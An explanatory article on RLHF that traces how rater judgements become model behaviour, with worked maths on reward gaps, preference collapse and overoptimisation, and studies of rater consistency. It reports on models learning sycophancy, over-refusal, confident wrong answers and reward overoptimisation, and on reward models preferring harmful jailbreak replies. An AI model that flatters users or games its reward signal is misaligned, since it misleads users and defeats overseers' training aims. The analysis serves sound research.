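# How RLHF turns human judgements into model behaviour: helpfulness, harm avoidance and uncertainty

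## How human judgements enter a model's training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Usually, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits goals that are hard to write down as rules but easy to recognise in examples, such as explaining clearly or refusing tactfully. Researchers used it on Atari games before applying it to text, and it became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

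A common claim is that, because the training signal comes from people's opinions, these opinions accumulate and determine what a model treats as helpful, what it refuses and how it expresses doubt. Their quality is also said to determine whether the model's answers are useful or only sound plausible. Testing this claim requires knowing where a person's opinion enters training and what happens to it afterwards.

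### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with a base model, a large network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict which word or word fragment comes next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how such a model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and a remark about the calendar for 2009. This output includes the right answer but doesn't read as a reply. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

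The first step is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with example answers and continues the next-word training on them until the model answers a question instead of adding more questions. Early recipes used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of which came from other models.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its examples word by word, but the examples don't show which answers are worse. Preference training, meaning any training on choices between responses, adds that information. It works on whole responses, pushing the model towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one.

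### What a rater sees

The choices come from raters, people who compare or score model responses for training. A rater typically sees a prompt, or a conversation so far, with two responses side by side, and chooses the better one. One such judgement is a preference comparison, and a collection of them is preference data. Some developers also ask how much better the chosen response is. Lambert gives a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early assistant work that doesn't allow ties. Before training, developers commonly reduce even these graded answers to a binary signal that records only which response won.

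Rating screens differ considerably in what else they ask of raters and what help they offer. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), a study of AI-written reports on charts, raters set sliders for seven qualities, including trustworthiness and unexpectedness, before picking the better report. They could also explain their choice in a text box. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns AI agents that handle private information, required an explanation of a minimum length. Its raters saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses only after committing to a first verdict, which they could then revise. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) gave raters reference notes retrieved for the query, so they could check facts against a source instead of relying on intuition. These research projects used unusually careful screens, whereas the standard recipe needs only the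 prompt, the two responses and the verdict.

Most raters do this as paid work. Lambert writes that the data behind the best-known models comes from professional workforces, which developers hire through specialist vendors. The developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers the comparisons in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of around $500,000. Developers expect to discard more of the data from early batches than from later ones. Other raters come from general platforms. *PrivacyAlign* recruited on Prolific, where people take part in studies for pay, and gave each rater guidelines and one practice example before the first real item. Ordinary users also contribute, by choosing between two answers in a chat service or clicking a thumbs-up button under a reply. In Lambert's account, it remains an open question who the professional raters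 are and whether anybody keeps the group diverse.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for human raters that developers tend to conflate. Raters may stand in for a model's designers on cases the designers have no time to judge, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or, as a group, they may hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Each role calls for a different pool of people and a different quality check. For example, agreement between raters is a good sign if they are all judging the same fact, but nearly irrelevant if they are there to represent a public that disagrees.

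### One comparison about one date

Suppose a user asks what year the lighthouse on a small island opened, and the correct answer is 1874. Response A reads, "The lighthouse opened in 1861." Response B reads, "I'm not sure of the exact year, but it was probably between 1870 and 1880." Response A is confident and wrong. Response B includes a hedge, which is wording that signals doubt, and gives a range that contains the right year. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Such a model answers like B when its knowledge is limited and gives a single year when its knowledge is reliable. The model could also have abstained by answering, "I don't know."

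A rater with a queue of items to finish reads both responses and does not look up the date. The rater picks response A because it answers the question, while response B seems to be written by someone who does not know the answer.

In Coyne's terms, the developer needed evidence about a fact, and this rater had none. The verdict is evidence of which answer a person finds more satisfying without checking it. The record doesn't capture that difference, because it contains only the prompt, the two answers and a mark that A won. It doesn't show that the year is wrong, that nobody checked it, or why the rater chose A. The rater may have liked A's brevity or directness, or half remembered some other lighthouse from 1861. The mark is also purely relative. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" response in preference data is often not a correct one; it only did better than the alternative, and both may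 be wrong.

### What the reward model can learn from it

The reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number instead of text. During training, it scores both responses, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that a rater would choose A. The training algorithm then adjusts the reward model to raise the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. After the lighthouse comparison, A's score rises relative to B's, and the scores of other responses that share A's features tend to rise too.

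Over many thousands of comparisons, the reward model learns to give more weight to features associated with preferred answers. If raters who do not check facts usually prefer a single year to a range, the reward model can learn that preference and predict their choices well. It cannot learn from these raters whether the year was right. If A had given 1874 instead, the rater would have read an equally direct sentence and picked it just as readily. Because the verdict is the same whether the year is right or wrong, collecting more verdicts of this kind averages out slips of attention but adds no information about whether the year is correct.

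Real data are better than this worst case. Some raters know the answer or look it up, and they favour correct responses. The reward model also retains knowledge from the language model it was built from, so for well-known dates it can learn to associate the preferred response with the correct one. Both of these help least with obscure facts.

A careful rater does not fully remove the difficulty. Suppose she looks up the lighthouse and picks B. The data record her choice but, again, not her reason, so the reward model may raise its score for accurate content or for the words "I'm not sure". If it learned only to favour those words, it would reward hedging on questions that the language model can answer well. To separate the two, the developer needs further comparisons in which the more accurate answer is not the hedged one, for instance one where a plain, correct year beats a needless range.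 The effect of any single judgement on the reward model therefore depends on the rest of the collection.

### Training against the score

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the language model a new set of prompts. The model generates several responses to each, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No rater needs to read these responses. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose method most descriptions of RLHF follow, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this step.

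Few users will ever ask about that lighthouse, so the year 1861 hardly matters, but the way the question was answered can affect responses to many other prompts. If a later prompt asks when an obscure choir was founded, and the sampled responses include a flat "1902" and a hedged range, a reward model that has learned the lesson above scores the flat answer higher. Training then makes flat answers to such questions more common. The mechanism allows this, but only experiments can show how often it happens in real training and how strong the effect is.

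Because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and the raters for the truth, developers usually keep the language model from moving too far in pursuit of the score. The quantity they maximise is

average reward-model score − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities for its responses have shifted. β is the optimisation strength: the larger it is, the harder training pushes towards high-scoring responses. (Lambert, like many technical writers, gives the letter β to the weight of the penalty itself, so his β runs the other way.) Developers can also apply the pressure without changing the model at all. In best-of-N they draw N responses and keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and a larger N pushes harder.

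To show whether the training worked, developers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's responses to another's. This is a fair test of whether people like the new answers more, but if the judges do not check dates either, the confident "1861" will count as an improvement.

### Other routes to the same end

Direct preference optimisation, introduced in May 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. Lambert presents it as a way to solve the same optimisation problem with fewer components. In the lighthouse case, the rater's mistake then affects the language model directly by raising the probability of A's sentence, including the wrong year, relative to B's.

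In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater and usually compares the responses under written rules. The earliest documented large-scale use was Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model received a prompt, two responses and principles from a written list, and picked the better response. Training then continued as usual. Cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. The lighthouse example doesn't fit the first half of that rule well, because a preference for confident answers that many raters share is a bias. Lambert lists several such preferences, including for longer answers and flattery. A judge model that hasn't memorised the date and has no search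 tool can't check it any better than the rater could.

A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as a unit test for a piece of code or a comparison with the known solution of a mathematics problem. The scoring itself involves no human judgement. A developer with an archive record of the lighthouse could score answers about it this way, and A would then get no credit for its confidence. But a check that accepts only the exact year would give B no credit either, so the person who designs the check still decides how much credit to give for honest doubt.

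### Where people still judge, and where they no longer do

Developers publish only part of how they train current models, but the published accounts agree that RLHF is now one stage among several. The Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 began with supervised fine-tuning, continued with training on about a million preference pairs, and ended with a small run on roughly 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was by contrast trained mainly on problems with checkable answers, and its developers added reward models for general preferences in a final mixed stage. By 2026 several developers, including Xiaomi and Nvidia, were training separate models for different skills and then using them as teachers for one final model.

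Lambert says the division of work between people and AI models depends on the stage. Models now write most example answers, except on some of the hardest problems. For preference comparisons, academic studies find that AI feedback works about as well as human feedback, but the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, while people still have to write the tests and establish the correct answers. Lambert helped build Tülu 3 and knows open training recipes first-hand, but for closed companies he has to rely on what they disclose and on industry talk.

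The companies' own documents partly support him. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes training towards the values in a written constitution and reports that it pays workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It does not specify how much weight the workers' selections carry relative to the constitution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, and Google (2026) repeats the list in a public summary of Gemini's training data. Neither document gives amounts or sources. Stanford CRFM, a centre that grades AI developers on openness, marks Google's methods of acquiring data as "Not disclosed" in its *Google Transparency Report*, partly because Google introduced its list with the words "for example".

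OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers and to follow written policies. Its account of training does not mention human ratings, but that account is only a few sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them.

Comparisons can also enter after a developer has finished its own training. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, business customers can tune a Gemini model by supplying prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response.

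In some newer designs, human judgements shape the scoring criteria, and AI judges apply those criteria to new outputs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) starts from people's choices between research reports. It trains a model to write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, for each query, and rewards that model when a judge model applying the rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. A rubric could reproduce people's shared taste for confident prose, as a reward model could, but a person can at least read the rubric and remove a bad criterion.

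Automatic checks have replaced opinion mainly where answers can be checked, especially in mathematics and code, and models now do much of the routine comparing. Training still relies on human preferences for tone, tact and the many questions without a checkable answer. Those preferences come either directly from raters or through a judge model that learned them earlier.

### The claim as a chain

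The claim that ratings accumulate into behaviour combines several linked claims, and it fails if any of them is false. The lighthouse example illustrates those links with a date, but the claim also covers other behaviour. Raters who mark down every answer on an alarming topic could teach over-refusal, in which a model turns away a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Raters who like to hear that they are right could teach sycophancy, in which a model agrees or flatters at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

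| Link | In the lighthouse example | Evidence that examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater to data | A rater does not check the year and marks A as better | Studies of how stable and accurate raters' judgements are |
| Data to reward model | Many such marks give confident single years a higher score | Audits of preference data and reward models |
| Reward model to trained behaviour | The model gives a single year where its knowledge is thin | Training experiments; mathematical theory of how optimisation enlarges a small bias |
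| Trained behaviour to user | Somebody copies "1861" into a guidebook | Observation of deployed systems and the people who use them |

Evidence about one stage of training does not establish what happens at another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings do not express a held preference, but this leaves open how much of the noise a reward model picks up. Similarly, if a finished product confidently gives wrong dates, that does not show that the raters caused the error. The habit may come from the text used to train the base model, from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, or from an automatic check that rewards lucky guesses. The most direct way to tell these causes apart is to run trials that change who or what does the judging and hold the rest of the training fixed.

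## What the mathematics predicts: how small biases in ratings grow

The step from preference data to a reward model and the step from the reward model to trained behaviour both have exact mathematical solutions under simplifying assumptions. These solutions show how far a given preference among raters should move a model. Because they take the raters' preferences as given, they can show what follows if raters favour confident guesses, but not whether real raters do.

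### From votes to a reward gap

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that raters choose response A over response B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

This is the logistic function. It gives 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Solving it for the rewards turns votes into a reward gap:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(p / (1 − p))

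where p is the share of raters who choose A. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the confident "1861" to the hedged range in the lighthouse example. The gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. A split of 80:20 gives a gap of 1.39, and one of 99:1 gives 4.6.

The gap measures how reliably raters choose one response, not how much better they think it is. A 60:40 split may mean that everyone finds the two responses nearly equal, or that six raters in ten strongly prefer A and the other four strongly prefer B.

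### From a reward gap to a habit

The developer then trains the language model to maximise the average reward minus (1/β) times the distance from the starting model. For a single prompt, the marginal value of giving a response more probability is its reward minus (1/β) × ln(trained probability / starting probability), plus a constant that is the same for all responses. At the optimum these marginal values are equal, because otherwise shifting some probability from a low-value response to a high-value one would improve the total. Solving for the trained probability gives

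trained probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising model output, gives a short proof that this optimum is the only one.

Some papers use β for the penalty weight, so their formula contains exp(reward/β). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) is one example. A β of 0.1 in those papers corresponds to β = 10 here.

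Suppose the starting model answers questions about obscure dates with a confident guess 30% of the time and a hedged range 70% of the time. If raters favour the guess 60:40, ideal training multiplies the odds of a guess by 1.5 to the power of β.

| β | Odds of a confident guess multiplied by | Share of confident guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% |

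The share passes 60% when β is a little above 3, and beyond that point the model gives the confident guess more often than raters chose it.

The formula also describes exactly how a bias compounds. If the developer trains at β = 1, takes the result as the new starting model and trains again on the same reward, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 again. Ten such rounds multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 10, as does one round at β = 10. This holds even if the developer collects fresh ratings for each round, as long as the raters still split 60:40. But if every round penalises distance from the original model rather than from the previous round's result, the ideal result stays at 39% however often the developer repeats the training.

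Published recipes use strong pressure by this measure. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell put the usual penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1, or β between 10 and 100. They calculate that at β = 10, an 80:20 preference between two equally likely responses becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%. At β = 100, the formula turns even a 51:49 preference into 98:2. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with no penalty at all, a 51:49 preference makes the ideal model give the majority's answer every time. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and stress that it happens even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. The growth comes from the training objective itself, so a more accurate reward model does not prevent it.

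Sometimes this growth is useful. If 40% of the raters chose the worse answer through inattention, a developer wants the model to give the better one far more than 60% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority removes this noise. But training amplifies the majority's choice in the same way when the minority wants something different, or when only the minority checked the date. Slocum and colleagues also link the effect to poor calibration, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option appears certain whether or not it is right.

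Both groups propose changing the penalty so that the model's output matches the proportions in the preferences more closely. Xiao and colleagues tried this on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and cut the mismatch between output and reward-model preferences by 29% and 41%. In the lighthouse case, a perfect match would stop the bias from growing, but the model would still give the confident guess 60% of the time.

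### Random errors and shared biases

Raters also make plain mistakes. If each label has a probability ε of ending up reversed, the share of recorded votes for A becomes

(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

If one label in five is reversed at random, a 60:40 preference becomes 56:44 and the reward gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24. If two in five are reversed, the preference becomes 52:48 and the gap falls to 0.08. The gap keeps its sign as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed. In the running example, at β = 10 and with one label in five reversed, the share of confident guesses reaches 83% instead of 96%. Random errors therefore weaken the effect of the raters' preferences on the model, whether those preferences are good or bad.

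Random label errors also increase the number of comparisons needed to learn the same preference. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a version of direct preference optimisation that corrects for randomly flipped labels. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 5 when 40% of labels are wrong. The bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a developer would need 25 times as many to return it to its value without flips.

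A bias that raters share has a different effect because it moves the gap in one direction. Suppose raters who looked up the date would favour the hedged range 60:40. The gap for the confident guess is then −0.41, and training at β = 10 cuts guesses from 30% to less than 1%. Now suppose nobody looks up the date, and a shared taste for direct answers adds 0.81 to the gap. The recorded preference becomes 60:40 for the guess, and the same training raises guesses from 30% to 96%.

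*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that errors in even independent judgements don't average out if a common condition shifts them the same way. The paper suggests that the strain of the work could be such a condition, for example for raters who also review distressing material. Checks for agreement between raters would miss the shift, because the affected raters agree. The paper offers only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, with no measurements yet, but the formula shows why a small shift could matter. If two responses are equally likely before training and raters' preferences between them move from 50:50 to 53:47, the trained model produces them in a ratio of 77:23 at β = 10.

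### When agreement scores higher than correction

The lighthouse calculation lumps all confident guesses together and gives them one reward. Real responses vary, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the analysis to that case. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief. A behaviour score g is 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, so the average of g is the rate of sycophancy. Their main theorem gives the exact change under ideal training:

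change in average g = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's own responses. It is positive when endorsing responses tend to have a higher value of exp(β × reward) than the others, and sycophancy then rises. For a yes-or-no behaviour the theorem becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of endorsing responses at the start, m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among them, and m₀ is the same average among correcting responses. The lighthouse numbers also fit the formula. With p = 0.3, m₁ = 1.5, m₀ = 1 and Z = 1.15, the change is 0.09, which raises the share from 30% to 39%.

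When β is small, whether endorsement becomes more or less common depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of endorsing responses minus that of correcting ones. When β is large, a few very high rewards can outweigh this gap. Suppose half of the starting responses endorse the belief, each with a reward of 1. The other half correct it, and one in twenty of these corrections has a reward of 3 while the rest have a reward of 0. Endorsing responses have the higher average reward, and at β = 1 their share rises to 58%. At β = 2 the few high-reward corrections outweigh this advantage, and the share of endorsing responses falls to 26%. A developer who tested only light training would wrongly predict that heavy training also increases endorsement.

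Best-of-N follows a similar theorem, but only the rank of each reward counts, so the size of a bias can have no effect. If a reward model scores every confident guess above every hedged range, best-of-N returns a guess whenever at least one of the N draws is a guess. If 30% of the model's answers are guesses to begin with, that happens 76% of the time with 4 draws and 97% of the time with 10. These figures are the same whether raters favoured guesses by 60:40 or 51:49.

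Shapira and colleagues connect the reward gap to raters' choices through a bias statistic, which they compute on mixed pairs (one endorsing and one correcting response). For each pair, they take the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters choose the endorsing response, and then average over all pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the mean reward gap, so its sign predicts the effect of light training.

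Endorsing responses can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose raters prefer 95% of the endorsing responses to the corrections by 60 to 40, but the other 5% are so absurd that they win only one comparison in 10,000. Endorsing responses then win 57% of the comparisons, but their average reward is slightly lower. If the raters' choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, even the average log-odds can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues can then guarantee the prediction only when the tilt is larger than an error term.

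The statistic measures a preference for whatever the user already believes, which may not favour either side of a debate. A reward model could therefore learn to favour agreement even from preference data with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users. Shapira and colleagues cite evidence that raters lean towards agreement. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief expressed in the prompt.

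As a remedy they derive an agreement penalty. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts this amount from the reward of each endorsing response:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the simple case where all responses that endorse a false belief have one reward and all responses that correct it have another, the penalty equals the gap between the two rewards. It returns the sycophancy rate to its level before preference training, and it changes the trained model less than any other adjustment that prevents a rise in sycophancy. It does not remove sycophancy the starting model already had. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and to have a reliable detector of agreement, and training could produce a model that exploits the detector's mistakes. The paper proves the result but does not test the penalty.

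Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions where the user either added a wrong guess or challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and this share was similar across the three models. They then ran best-of-N with another language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

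The reward model therefore scored correction higher on most prompts, and optimisation helped on those. The 30 to 40% may also partly reflect style, because the instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more assertive text, which reward models may score higher whatever its content. The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the best-of-N winners, so the second result confirms that selection follows the measured gap but does not show that the raters caused the gap. The researchers also found that one model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than at its supervised starting point.

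### One reward for raters with different criteria

A reward model gives each response a single score, although the ratings come from people who may apply different criteria. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater was or which instructions applied. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each beats the others on average.

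In the lighthouse example, suppose raters also see a third response, C, which reads "I don't know." Sixty per cent of raters want a direct answer and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40 per cent dislike unsupported claims and rank the responses B, C, A.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident year | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: hedged range | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
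| C: "I don't know" | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, yet B gets the higher reward because everybody prefers it to C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards imply that A beats B only 42% of the time. If the developer removes C from the data, A gets the higher reward, although no rater has changed their mind. So the set of responses being compared can change which one the reward model favours. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that standard RLHF is sensitive even to near-copies of a response, and it proposes giving such copies less weight.

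Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US award for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are in that group and lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. A mention adds 1.2 units of value per user on average, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it. Training at β = 10 would divide the odds of a mention by about a million.

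The learned order matches average value when the hidden differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, outside such cases, no method can always recover average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

They also tested mixed criteria on real ratings, using a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test set contained jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 52.4% of these prompts. Training on the harmlessness half reduced this to 3.7%, but that reward model was no better than chance at judging which harmless answer was more helpful. Training on both halves gave 25.1%, a compromise that no rater had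 chosen. When the researchers had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the low end, the figure fell to 13.4%, and the model judged helpfulness almost as well as before. These results cover only the reward models, since the researchers did not use them to train a chatbot.

### Pressing too hard on an imperfect score

The reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes of its own, which we have ignored so far. Strong optimisation favours the responses that the reward model overrates. In overoptimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls.

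The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the raters and define true quality. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against these and tracked the gold score, which rose and later fell. With d as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants that depend on the reward model, the curves were

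- best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The best-of-N formula, chosen from data up to N = 1,000, also predicted results up to N = 60,000. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the later loss.

If the reward model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would partly select for noise, but it would never lower true quality. Because true quality did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have had some other form or that other failures also contributed.

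Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates, as judged by GPT-4, of models trained this way.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, now offer one. In their model, the achievable gain in true quality grows as

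√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. A developer should therefore allow more divergence only in step with the logarithm of the data, because anything beyond that risks overoptimisation. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed the predicted curve closely. It kept roughly the same shape when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. The returns are small: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%.

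In both sets of experiments, the gold model supplied the labels and also defined the truth, so the labels contained at most random errors. A bias that real raters share would cause further error beyond overoptimisation, and these curves would not show it.

### Where real training departs from the formulas

The formula for the ideal model treats every prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum. Shapira and colleagues also assume unlimited data and exact optimisation. A real reward model generalises from one prompt to another, by an amount that the formula does not give. Real training runs also stop early. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty on divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner. The shares in the lighthouse table are therefore the result of ideal training, and a short run may produce only part of the predicted change.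 The shares also depend on the rewards keeping their Bradley–Terry scale, because rescaling the rewards changes the effect of a given β.

The effect is weak where the starting model is already confident, because p × (1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears if a model is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. How confident it has to be depends on β. With the 60:40 preference, a confident guess that starts at 1% rises to 1.5% at β = 1, but to 37% at β = 10. One that starts at 1 in 10,000 stays below 1% even at β = 10, and a real training run might never sample it. The largest changes should therefore appear where the starting model is uncertain, which for dates means the obscure ones.

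Other training signals can also offset a bias, because rewards add up inside the exponent. If a developer combined the raters' reward with an automatic check that deducted one point for a wrong year, the gap for "1861" would fall from +0.41 to −0.59, and training would make that answer rarer.

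## Studies of the raters: how stable and how accurate their judgements are

A 60:40 split between raters has the same effect in the formulas whether the majority knew the answer, guessed, or would have chosen differently the next day. Researchers have tested raters more directly by repeating questions, secretly swapping answers and checking whether their judgements were correct. How to interpret a poor result depends on what the developer wanted from the raters.

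### What counts as a good judgement

Each of Coyne's three roles implies a different standard for raters. Raters who extend the designers' judgement do well if they choose what the designers would have chosen. OpenAI's InstructGPT team took this view. It wrote that it was aligning the model to the team's own preferences, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

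Raters who give evidence about a fact do well if they are right, even where the designers disagree. If the fact is what a community believes, a single rater can't establish it, so the pool as a whole has to resemble the community. When raters have the authority to decide a question themselves, there is no correct answer to check them against. They should be assessed on whether the pool is representative and whether its members hold the views they record.

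The vote for "1861" in the lighthouse example is a mistake by the second standard, but by the third it may be a legitimate vote for direct answers. Many instructions don't specify the standard. InstructGPT's raters had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this doesn't specify whose idea of harm to apply. He suspects that this vagueness partly explains why raters often disagree.

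Experts disagree too. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rate would be about the same if 83% of experts preferred one report and 17% the other in every pair. Agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An expert who dissents on a legal report may well be mistaken, but dissent on an arts report may reflect a different taste.

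### Asking the same question twice

By any of these standards, a judgement is of little use if the same rater would reverse it a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not, to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

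Ten people is a small sample, and some may have changed their answers to "about the same" rather than reversed them. But the task should have favoured stability, since the raters were judging how they wanted their own questions answered. The researchers excluded slight preferences from their later experiments because they were so unstable, but a binary training signal gives them the same weight as strong ones.

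Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. Raters scored chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers used a model that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of closely matching items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

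By this measure, 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater, however, gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their own pairs. The median can be this far above the overall rate only if raters with many pairs were much more consistent than the typical rater, whose rate may rest on just a few pairs. The 20% figure is therefore the safer guide to how often PRISM scores conflict.

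In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person had scored exactly the same reply from the same model more than once, with a gap of 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by probable cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real opinion to report. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
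- In 14 cases, they judged that the rater had constructed a preference on the spot. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.
- They put four down to errors such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled view.

The sample is small and contains only contradictions, so it can't show what share of all ratings lack an opinion behind them. The sorting also depended on content. For example, a contradiction about a greeting counted as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. Scores out of 100 may drift even if a rater's choice between two replies would stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between replies that clearly differ in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

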